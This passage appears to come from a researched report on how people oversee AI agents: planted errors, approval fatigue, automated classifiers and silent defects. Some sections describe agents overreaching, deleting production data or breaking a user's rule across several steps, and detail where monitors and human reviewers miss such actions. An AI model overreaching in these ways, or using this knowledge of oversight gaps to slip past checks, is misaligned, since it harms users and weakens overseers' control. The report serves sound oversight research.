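Supporters of planted errors also expect them to improve detection. They argue that people stay attentive when errors are common enough to expect and when they hear about each one they miss. When an AI system is good, its errors are rare, and overseers don't hear about misses that go unnoticed.

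### Why rare errors are easier to miss

*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a 2005 experiment in which Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues had people look for targets in simulated baggage images. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Wolfe summed up this pattern, known as the prevalence effect, as "if you don't find it often, you often don't find it" (quoted in Scientific American's *Tumors and concealed weapons beware*). *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) notes that trained radiologists and airport screeners show it too.

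People are also more likely to miss a kind of target that rarely appears. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analyzed millions of searches by players of a search game. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An overseer who regularly corrects an agent's file names could therefore still miss its first attempt to delete a backup.

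There are several explanations for why people miss rare targets. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that hit rates and false-alarm rates both fall when targets are rare, which suggests that people need stronger evidence before they report one. It also reports that people look at fewer objects before they give up. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* instead argues that people disengage from the task more often when there is seldom anything to find.

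### Bursts of frequent targets

Wolfe and his colleagues later tried seven remedies, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one of them helped people find more of the rare targets. The researchers interrupted the ordinary work with a short burst of images, half of which contained a target, and told people after each response in the burst whether they were right. People then found more of the rare targets in the ordinary images, where they received no feedback, but they also raised more false alarms.

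Feedback on all the ordinary work would probably have made things worse. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier studies in which people missed more rare targets when they received feedback on every item. If 99 items in 100 are fine, almost all the feedback confirms that "fine" was the right answer. The burst avoids this because it gives feedback when targets are common, and people seem to carry the expectation of frequent targets back into their ordinary work.

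Another remedy eliminated the prevalence effect by changing the question. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment in which people picked the item that looked *most* like a target, instead of deciding whether a target was present. This task is active because it requires an answer every time. But somebody must then decide whether the chosen item is a target, and when other researchers added that step, the effect returned.

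### Fictional weapons in real bags

Airports have the longest practical experience with planted errors. Many countries require a system called threat image projection, which works roughly as follows:

1. The system stores X-ray images of guns, knives, bombs and other threats.
2. While passengers' bags go through the machine, it selects some of them at random and chooses a threat, a position and an angle for each.
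3. It blends the threat into the image of the real bag, matching the colors and brightness to the objects that overlap it.
4. The screener examines the image and decides whether the bag is safe.
5. If the screener flags the threat, a message immediately reveals that it was fictional.
6. The system records the response and calculates the screener's hit rate. Under European Union rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they resume work.

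Becker and colleagues cite research which found that detection rates rose at airports that adopted the system, compared with airports that had not. Screeners also said it made the work more engaging. But the airports may have differed in other ways, and the authorities classify performance data, so outside researchers can't easily check how large the benefit is or which settings work best.

The fictional threats don't always look real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 projected images from one European airport. The screeners judged 34% of them unrealistic. Some threats appeared to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe, and others were where no terrorist would put them, such as on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of threats projected onto loose items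 in a tray, but only 8% of those projected into bags.

Screeners at this airport caught 88% of the fictional threats. Riz à Porta and colleagues expect screeners to catch fewer real threats, because unrealistic images are generally easier to spot. The researchers consider the scores more useful for comparing screeners, since those who catch more fictional threats also do better on a separate certification test.

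Reviewers could learn to recognize planted errors in AI output by features that real errors lack. For example, a bug that another program inserts into a code change may use different variable names from the surrounding code. Reusing errors that the AI system has made would avoid this problem, but an incident log contains only the errors that somebody found, and those are probably easier to find than the ones that everybody missed.

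### People find what the planted errors resemble

Becker and colleagues tested whether planted targets help people find other kinds of target. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among L-like shapes, and one display in ten contained a T. Scattering 50 extra displays with a T among 250 ordinary ones, with feedback on the extra ones, helped students find a larger share of the ordinary targets. This worked about as well as a burst, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%.

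In the second experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. When every planted target was a T, they found more of the ordinary Ts but no more of the Os, and the reverse held when every planted target was an O. When 20% of the planted targets were of one kind, they detected that kind a little better.

Eye tracking in a third experiment suggested that this happened because planted targets changed where students looked more than how thoroughly they searched. Planting raised the overall hit rate from 68% to 76%, but students did not examine more items before they gave up. They looked first at items that resembled the letter they had seen most often in the planted displays.

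The fourth experiment removed the feedback for some students. Their detection of the commonly planted letter still improved, so seeing more targets was enough to help. Detection of the less commonly planted letter improved only when students received feedback, perhaps because without it they never learned about the planted targets they had missed.

The participants were students looking for letters that share almost no features, so the results may exaggerate how narrow the benefit is. In Wolfe's burst experiment, the planted guns and knives were different from those in the ordinary images, and detection still improved. Even so, an employer who plants only wrong totals shouldn't expect overseers to get better at noticing missing security checks.

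A study of automation failures during training found a similarly narrow effect. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had engineering students run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail, but only half saw it fail in training, where it missed two of ten faults.

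In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Among the students who had only received the warning, 80% overlooked this fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses in training. With about ten students in each group, the size of the gap is uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain it. When the aid missed another fault later, 22% of the warning-only group and 18% of the other group overlooked it. By then the warning-only group had also experienced a miss. A visible failure makes people more alert, at least briefly, and training had given the other group that experience when a mistake did no harm.

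But training on missed alarms didn't help students notice a wrong diagnosis. When the aid misdiagnosed the last fault, 74% of students followed its advice, with almost no difference between the groups. In an earlier experiment, the same laboratory had given trainees wrong diagnoses instead. Those trainees later checked diagnoses more carefully but didn't watch more closely for missed alarms.

Checking more carefully also has limits. A fifth of the students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had looked up all the information they needed to prove it wrong. Like the pilots who looked straight at the wrong autopilot mode, they saw the evidence but missed the error.

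### Steady and varying failure rates

An experiment by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, casts doubt on the idea that people catch a larger share of a machine's failures when it is less reliable, as they should if frequent errors keep them attentive. The 24 participants flew the same kind of simulation as in the experiment on handing the engine task back, doing other tasks by hand while automation monitored the gauges. Sixteen malfunctions occurred every 10 minutes, and participants had to catch the ones the automation missed.

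The automation always missed two of the 16 for some participants and seven for others. For the rest, it alternated between the two rates every 10 minutes. Participants with the alternating automation soon caught more than 80% of its failures, while those with a constant rate caught far fewer. Those who always faced seven failures did no better than those who always faced two.

This suggests that a constant failure rate encourages complacency even when it is high, because people form a fixed idea of the machine and stop checking it. But with so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference between the two constant rates. Even the lower rate, two failures every 10 minutes, is far from rare. And nobody told participants about the failures they had missed, so the result doesn't show that frequent errors *with* feedback would fail to prevent complacency.

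An employer who plants errors should vary the daily number, because an overseer who learns that there are always five could relax after finding the fifth.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the same advantage for varying reliability in research with 40 participants, but when people only had to watch the gauges, they caught failures very efficiently whether or not the rate varied. A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, also concludes that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for attention. Someone who approves an agent's commands while writing a report has their attention divided in this way, and letting them do only the approvals might help as much as planting errors.

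### Estimating how many errors remain

Planted errors also make it possible to estimate how many real errors an overseer has missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by tagging some fish, releasing them and seeing what share of a later catch has tags.

Suppose an employer plants S errors and the overseer catches s of them. The overseer's hit rate on planted errors is s/S. If the hit rate on real errors is the same, and the overseer finds n real errors, then

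estimated number of real errors = n ÷ (s/S) = nS/s

In a hypothetical case, an employer plants 20 errors in a week's work. The overseer catches eight of them and also finds 12 real errors. If the overseer catches real errors at the same rate as planted ones, the work contains an estimated 12 × 20 / 8 = 30 real errors, and the overseer misses about 18 of them. Someone has to confirm that the 12 are errors, because counting false alarms would inflate the estimate.

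Twenty planted errors give only a rough estimate of an overseer's hit rate. If an overseer catches eight of them, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 61%, which would put the number of real errors between about 20 and 55.

The estimate also assumes that planted and real errors are equally hard to find, and planting more errors doesn't make that assumption any safer. The same 12 discoveries imply very different totals if it is wrong:

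| True hit rate on real errors | Real errors in the work | Real errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (real errors are easier) | 20 | 8 |
| 40% (equally hard) | 30 | 18 |
| 20% (real errors are harder) | 60 | 48 |

The last row is the most worrying, because artificial errors tend to stand out. An employer who relied on the formula would believe 18 errors remained when there were 48.

Using genuine cases reduces this problem. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study in which researchers inserted 50 cancer cases and 50 normal ones into a hospital's regular breast screening over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. The researchers knew which cases were cancers, so they could count the misses directly.

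### Planted errors in reviews of AI output

Recent work has mostly used planted errors to test AI reviewers rather than human ones. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes an AI checker for scientific papers. Its developers planted 90 mistakes in 15 papers to measure the share it caught, and had people check 316 of its warnings about published papers to see how many were justified. An employer could test human overseers both ways, since planted errors alone don't measure false alarms.

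Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers for *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* The best AI system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Human overseers may also miss omissions, such as a backup step that an agent leaves out, because there is nothing to look at. Litvak doesn't know how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers, so the 71 isn't an estimate of how many real errors the best system would catch.

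Expectations also affect AI reviewers. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a Claude model checked financial summaries drafted by another AI and could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time. When the researchers told it that the error rate was 3%, although it was really 30%, it made about seven fewer lookups per draft, where nine would have covered every line. The study tested only one model, but the result fits the idea that reviewers check more when they expect more errors.

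The study of 1,053 paid testers measured whether people overseeing AI would block a dangerous command swapped into an approval prompt. It didn't test whether regularly planting errors would improve their performance. A trial could give half of a group of overseers planted errors for several weeks, then compare how many errors of a different kind each half caught. If overseers got better at catching only the kinds that had been planted, employers could still use planted errors to measure oversight, but should expect them to improve it less.

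### What planting costs

In Becker and colleagues' first experiment, planted targets raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. Reaching 25% would take many more planted errors where real errors are rarer. If an AI system makes 10 errors in 1,000 actions, an employer would have to add 320 faulty actions to reach 25%, giving the overseer about a third more to review. Reaching even 10% would take 100 faulty actions. Fewer might be enough, but these experiments don't show how few.

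Adding a second reviewer may be a better use of time than planting errors. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen the images.

Planted errors can also lead to more false alarms. These rose in Wolfe's experiment but not in Becker and colleagues', probably because a harmless object in a bag can resemble a weapon, while a T is unmistakable once someone looks at it. Correct AI output can look wrong too, so overseers may respond more like Wolfe's participants.

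The signal detection example shows how many false alarms planted errors could add. By the afternoon, that overseer caught 14 of 20 errors and wrongly stopped about 29 correct actions. Suppose planted errors brought the criterion back to 0 and left sensitivity at 2.40. The overseer would then catch about 18 errors but wrongly stop about 113 correct actions, which is more than 20 extra false alarms for each extra error caught. That could be worthwhile for commands that delete data, but hardly for the wording of emails.

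### When an overseer approves a planted error

At an airport, missing a fictional gun is harmless because the gun exists only in the image. But a planted bug could reach customers if the overseer approved it, or another agent could build on the faulty code before anyone removed it.

The safest planted error is one that can't take effect. For an approval prompt, the software can show a dangerous command that it won't run even if the overseer approves it. For a code change, it can put the error in a separate copy, discard that copy after the review, and block the release of any code that still contains an error from its list of planted ones. The overseer must also finish checking the real change, because it may contain errors too.

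Bainbridge rejected the idea of making automation fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. Revealing each planted error straight after the decision should reduce this risk, since the overseer learns that the AI system didn't make it. Any loss of trust may also be limited. In the life-support experiments, students who had experienced one kind of failure became warier of the function that had failed, but not of the whole aid.

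### Testing the system or the person

Employers can also use the records that show whether oversight works to rank and punish individual overseers. Someone who could lose shifts over a missed planted error has a reason to flag anything doubtful and to share tips with colleagues on how to recognize the planted ones. Both would raise the scores without making anyone better at finding real errors.

Individual scores are also unreliable when they rest on few planted errors. Suppose an overseer catches 85% of planted errors in the long run, and the employer requires 80% each month. With 20 planted errors a month, the overseer would fall short about one month in six by chance alone. If 20 such overseers each face 20 planted errors, their combined score has a standard error of about two percentage points, compared with eight for each person. An employer can use the combined score to judge whether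 oversight works, and give individual results only to the overseers, as feedback on what they missed.

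## The case for automated checks and fewer human decisions

An employer who plants errors may find that overseers catch hardly any of them. Anthropic found this, and in August 2026 it began replacing approval prompts in Claude Code with an automated check by default.

That change reflects the fifth view of oversight, which holds that people shouldn't watch routine actions. Automated checks handle those, and people decide only the few matters where a mistake would do serious harm or where the right answer depends on what they want. Even diligent people's minds can wander while monitoring, as Casner and Schooler found with pilots. Mitchell and colleagues point out that users of agents are also pursuing their own goal while judging whether each of the agent's steps is safe, so they have less attention to spare.

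### How the automated check works

Claude Code's "auto mode" sorts actions by the harm they could do. Anthropic described the arrangement in March 2026:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead.
2. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because version control software records every change and lets somebody review or undo it later.
3. A second AI model, the classifier, examines everything else, including most commands. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving.

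When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the user goes back to approving actions by hand. The classifier wrongly blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from Anthropic employees' work, but it missed 17% of the 52 real harmful actions in the company's test set.

### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command

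For its August study, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not which behavior it measured. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. Anthropic also gave the commands to the classifier.

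The testers caught 13.6% of the commands, and the classifier caught 89%. The published totals imply this breakdown:

| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Adding the testers as a second check would have stopped only six more commands, raising the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers blocked 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed, where a second check was most needed. Similarly, the radiologists did worst on the findings the AI got wrong.

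Approval fatigue seems to explain part of the result. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. But if testers had kept blocking at their early rate, the overall share caught would have risen only from about 14% to 17%, so asking them less often would not have been enough to make their approval a useful safeguard.

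### What the comparison leaves out

The testers weren't working on their own projects. They lost nothing by approving a destructive command in a practice environment, and may have cared mostly about finishing. People whose own customers' records are at risk have more reason to read the prompt. Alexey Grigorev's own database was at risk and he still agreed to destroy it, but we can't tell from one accident how often that happens.

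Anthropic also sells the product and benefits when agents run longer without interruption. It reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) agreed that constant requests for approval don't lead to safe behavior, but he wanted more independent confirmation of the company's security claims.

Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the testers, so nobody can calculate how well they distinguished dangerous commands from safe ones. It also doesn't say whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point in each session. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been hastier from the start.

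The study also tested only a passive role. Nobody asked the testers to predict what a command would do, carry out part of the work, or write down what a cleanup should delete. The result is strong evidence that an automated check beats a person clicking "approve", but it doesn't show whether the check would beat an overseer with an active role.

Even simple approval can do better than it did here. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as spending money and sending messages. Seven of the actions exceeded what the user had requested. One group decided whether to approve each action, another had an automated reviewer, and a third wrote standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence.

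The rule-writers blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the approvers and 14.5 points less than the automated reviewer. Yan's counts imply rates of about 40% for the rule-writers, 60% for the approvers and 54% for the automated reviewer. Participants judged familiar consequences, answered few requests and met overreach in more than a third of the actions. Errors are much rarer in ordinary use, so the 60% probably overstates how well approval works there, although the testers' lack of a stake may have lowered the figure.

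Yan's experiment also casts doubt on the idea that people decide better when they decide less often. The rule-writers answered about 11 prompts instead of 18, yet they let more overreach through. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most of the decisions back to them. They approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead. The groups differed in several ways, so fewer prompts may not have caused the increase in overreach.

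### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared real manually approved sessions with auto mode sessions from May and June 2026. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

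All these sessions came from accounts that had opted in to data use, and the company's safety system had flagged every one for review, so the percentages are shares of flagged sessions. If the system flagged 1 in 100 manual sessions but 3 in 100 auto mode sessions, serious harm would occur in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, and manual approval would look slightly safer.

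Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends manual approval for sensitive work and unfamiliar code. If users reason similarly, manual sessions will include more of the work where a mistake does serious damage.

The company still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. That advice fits the fifth view, but it relies on users to recognize a high-stakes change before it happens and switch modes.

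### Plans and commands

Users of Claude Code approved 93% of permission prompts in March and 97% by August, but they reject 39% of plans. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point bypassed the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off. Adding an automated check to those sessions doesn't take away human review, because nobody was answering prompts in them.

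The contrast between prompts and plans suggests that what people review matters as well as how often they review it. Users can compare a plan with their original request, while a command may give them little idea of its purpose or effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files. In 31 reports, the approval prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval.

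People also seem more useful for correcting an agent's direction than for catching dangerous actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke et al., 2026) surveyed 203 developers about why they stepped in. 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or headed the wrong way, and 51% said it had changed more than they asked. Only 34% mentioned risky or destructive commands. A plan lets a user correct a misunderstanding before the agent acts on it.

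However, the rejection rates don't prove that people review plans better, because plans may deserve rejection more often. If 39% of plans misread the request and 3% of commands were unwelcome, users who judged everything perfectly would have the same rejection rates. A fair comparison would put the same error in a plan for some users and in a command for others.

Many developers who review an agent's code carefully still approve some of its actions without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often did this for at least one type of action, compared with 67% of the others. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. Knowing the risks doesn't seem to help much either. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving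 agents often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't. These figures are self-reported. Heavier users may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions, although the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for usage.

### Sorting by what somebody can undo

If people are to make only a few decisions, the usual rule is to give them the irreversible ones. An agent must ask a person before it does anything that nobody can undo, and may take other actions without asking. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), only 0.8% of about a million agent actions appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that took 1,000 actions a day would ask a person about roughly eight of them. The figure is rough because a model classified each action individually.

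A company might sort an agent's work like this:

| Action | Can somebody undo it? | Human review |
|---|---|---|
| Read a project file | There is nothing to undo | None |
| Edit the newsletter code | Yes, through version control | With the finished work |
| Delete a production database | Only from a separate backup | Before the action |
| Email 1,200 customers | No | Before the action |

The same command can be reversible in one place and not in another. Grigorev's "destroy" command would have done much less harm if his backups had been somewhere it couldn't reach. A check based only on the type of command would miss this difference.

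Undoing an error also depends on noticing it, so reversibility offers little protection against a silent defect, an error that no test or warning reveals. A programmer can reverse a faulty change to the billing code in seconds, but the company may have sent thousands of wrong bills before anybody finds it.

Harmless steps can also add up to a harmful result. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a report, then asks to send the report to the auditor. The recipient and the type of action are acceptable, but sending the report would break the user's rule because of the rows the agent added several steps earlier.

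Some decisions should stay with people even when they can be reversed. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers wanted the agent to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when their instructions were ambiguous. A classifier can't resolve an ambiguity if the user hasn't said what they want. Companies can also always require a person's approval for particular actions. Claude Code lets users and organizations do this with "ask" rules, and no mode automatically approves an action that matches one.

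A decision may not look important when it comes up. In the trial by Herdağdelen and colleagues, a manager who reviewed only the final recommendation would have seen it after the four choices about method had largely determined it.

### Reviewing in batches

When work is reversible, people can review it later, in batches. Nuro, for example, runs agents overnight and has finished code changes ready for review by morning. This interrupts people less often, but an early error can spoil everything the agent builds on it.

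In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) tested checkpoints during the task as a compromise. The study's 48 participants monitored agents and repaired their mistakes. The checkpoints cut completion time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them. In the researchers' earlier study of eight people, users usually looked for an error by rereading the agent's history from the beginning.

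A simplified calculation shows the trade-off. Let c be the time a check takes, t the time a step takes, and p the chance that a step goes wrong. If someone checks every k steps and an error wastes half a batch on average, the extra time per step is roughly

c/k + ptk/2

This is smallest when k = √(2c/(pt)). With a one-minute check (c), 20-second steps (t) and a 2% error rate (p), the best interval (k) is about 17 steps. With a 0.5% error rate, it is about 35 steps.

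Batching might also reduce the prevalence effect. In this example, only 2% of steps contain an error, but about 29% of 17-step batches do, so the reviewer more often has an error to find. The calculation assumes that the reviewer always finds the error. Zhou and colleagues measured time and preference, so their experiment can't show whether people caught a larger share of errors at checkpoints.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) uses a simulation to explore how many requests a reviewer should receive when actions can't wait. The simulated reviewer is perfectly reliable up to a set capacity, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further request, down to 20%. With a capacity of 25 requests, sending the reviewer all 125 test actions let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Sending only the riskiest 64% of the actions reduced that to 42%.

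More review therefore made the simulated system less safe, but only because Turan built fatigue into the model. The 64% figure is no guide to practice either, because about two thirds of the test actions were dangerous enough to need a person's approval or a block. Real reviewers also aren't perfect to begin with, since Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in their sessions.

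### A person who hasn't followed the work

Someone who makes only eight decisions a day may lack situation awareness when making each one. The manual operators Bainbridge described came in early to catch up. A Claude Code user who takes over after three blocked actions may have watched none of the work, and has to start just when something seems to be going wrong.

Hossain and colleagues provide some evidence on how much a better briefing helps. They had 80 volunteers review requests from agents whose work they hadn't followed. Each person made 12 decisions, and half the requests would have broken a restriction set by the user. Four groups saw different amounts of information:

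| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

In the invoice example, the last version stated that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent was about to send it to the auditor, but left reviewers to judge whether this broke the rule. Compared with the short description, it made reviewers better at telling unsafe requests from legitimate ones (sensitivity rose from about 1.3 to 1.8) and more inclined to refuse (the criterion fell from about 0.75 to 0.19).

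Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. It is uncertain whether stating the consequence helped beyond the full log. After adjustment, the difference was 7.9 points in its favor, but the plausible range ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers with either version approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests.

No group in the experiment had followed the agent's work, so it didn't measure how much reviewers lost by arriving late. Unsafe requests were also far more common than they would be in practice. The longest workflow had 12 steps, and someone called into a task with hundreds would have much more to reconstruct. The briefing also has to come from a reliable record. Hossain and colleagues' software builds it from logged actions rather than the agent's own account, but in a separate test it detected only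 89% of violations, and a reviewer would not be clearly told about the rest.

People can still play an active role in the few decisions that reach them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two kinds of human review in Amazon's Bedrock Agents service. In one, a person confirms the proposed action. In the other, called "return of control", the person can change the action's details or add context before it runs. For the email to 1,200 customers, the company could leave the number of recipients blank and have the person look it up in the customer database before seeing the agent's figure.

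## Whether more involvement means more errors caught

A person who has to look up how many customers an email will reach may still miss other problems with it. Every active role rests on the assumption that people catch more errors when they are more involved.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who review only an agent's output can't reliably catch its errors, so they should supervise it more closely while it works. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites studies, including those of Cocoa and Magentic-UI, as finding that people and agents do better together than agents do alone. But a user can improve the result by supplying missing information without catching any errors.

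Critics reply that involvement may only make overseers busier and more confident. An overseer can run tests, ask questions, feel thorough and still approve the error. In Anthropic's trial, analysts worked closely with their agent for an hour and still mostly adopted the side it had been assigned by coin flip.

Few experiments can settle whether more involvement means more errors caught. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) notes that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks and proxy measures. A study from October 2026 comes closer, because it recorded what people felt, what they did and whether they fixed the error.

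### Thirty-six programmers and their agent

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) began by interviewing 12 regular AI users. Some described staying busy without thinking about the content. One said that even a long exchange could consist mostly of replies such as "yes", "no" and "this did not work, fix this". It took a visible error, such as the AI citing an article that didn't exist, for several of them to realize that they weren't checking.

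The researchers then gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks each. A coding agent wrote the code straight into the file. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. Their code had to pass automatic checks before they could hand in each task, and the instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functions.

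The tasks came in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote correct code for one task, code with a silent defect for another, and code that visibly failed the checks for the third. The silent defects passed the checks, so participants could find them only by reading the code, thinking about the requirements or running a well-chosen test.

One task was to total the charges on members' accounts, subtracting refunds and ignoring cancellations. The agent's code ignored refunds as well, so a member who had paid $50 and received $50 back would have a total of $50 instead of zero. Running the code on a fully refunded charge would reveal this error, but running it on a cancelled charge wouldn't.

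Dissanayake and colleagues measured oversight in three ways:

- *Perceived oversight* is how well people think they checked. After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how thorough they had been and how confident they were that the code met every requirement.
- *Behavioral oversight* is what they visibly did to check, such as reading the code, returning to the requirements or running their own examples.
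- *Effective oversight* is whether they found and fixed the defect.

Someone might run the refund code on a cancelled charge, see the right total and feel sure of it. That person would do well on the first two measures and fail the third.

### Confident and wrong

Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round (27.8%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51.4%). They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 in 79% of the tasks where they missed the defect. Average confidence in the first round was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they hadn't. Between rounds, they learned how their first three solutions had done, but their confidence on the silent-defect tasks hardly changed.

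Ratings of thoroughness were more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. The sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. However, they gave these ratings after finishing, so finding the bug may have made them feel more thorough.

Nearly everyone was active. In 65 of the 71 tasks with silent defects, participants did some checking beyond the compulsory checks. Most of the failures came later:

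| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Did extra checking | 92% | 91% |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 50% | 63% |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 42% | 57% |
| Recognized the defect | 31% | 54% |
| Fixed it, by any route | 28% | 51% |

Extra checking was equally common in both rounds, so it can't explain the improvement. People targeted their checks better in the second round and, more importantly, understood the results better.

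The critics are therefore right that activity alone proves little, but the type of activity mattered a great deal. Participants fixed 26 of the 40 defects when they checked a risk specific to the task, and two of the 31 when they did not. Part of this gap is inevitable, since the researchers chose defects that routine checks would miss. Better programmers may also have known where to look and how to fix what they found. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects, intermediate ones 39% and beginners 17%, although only seven people were advanced and six were beginners. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

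Some participants left the checking to the agent. One asked it to write tests and then ran them. This can work if the person understands what the tests cover, but an agent that has misunderstood refunds may build the same mistake into its tests.

In five tasks, participants produced evidence that exposed the defect but didn't recognize it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats noticing a cue and interpreting it as separate parts of monitoring. These participants seem to have failed at interpreting the cue, like the pilots who looked straight at the wrong autopilot mode. Writing down the expected result before running a test might make the mismatch easier to notice, as in the newsletter example.

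### What the extra minutes mean

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. They went without typing for 62% of the time when they resolved it and 43% when they missed it. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that participants may have been reading or reasoning during these pauses. An employer who judged overseers by how much they clicked and typed would miss this kind of work.

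But neither result shows that slowing people down would make them catch more errors. Fixing a bug takes time, and a person who asks the agent to fix it may type nothing while waiting. Differences between the tasks also suggest that time alone isn't enough. Participants spent an average of 8.7 minutes on a task in which the agent wrongly merged back-to-back classes in a timetable, and one of 12 fixed the error. They spent an average of 6.1 minutes on the refund task, and nine of 12 fixed the error there.

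Eye tracking and heart-rate measurements didn't reliably distinguish tasks where people resolved the defect from tasks where they missed it. For now, checking whether these overseers caught an error requires knowing where the error was.

### One success after a failure

Interviewees said that visible failures made them pay more attention. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9.1%) when they had completed one correct task in between. This suggests that a single success can undo most of the extra caution.

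The groups are too small to rely on. The 24 tasks came from twelve people, and the 11 came from six. If those six had fixed one more defect, a simple test on the task counts would have missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. But overall, participants resolved about two in five silent defects whether or not a visible failure had come earlier in the same round. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If it holds up, an employer who uses planted errors to keep overseers alert would have to plant them very often.

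The improvement in the second round is also hard to interpret. Participants had practiced, and their first results had made some of them suspicious. One decided that "there might be a trap in the questions". Dissanayake and colleagues don't report how often people wrongly objected to correct code, so the improvement could reflect better judgment, more suspicion or both. Because they didn't include a passive group, they can show how active overseers fail but not whether passive ones would have failed more often.

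### Keeping busy with something else

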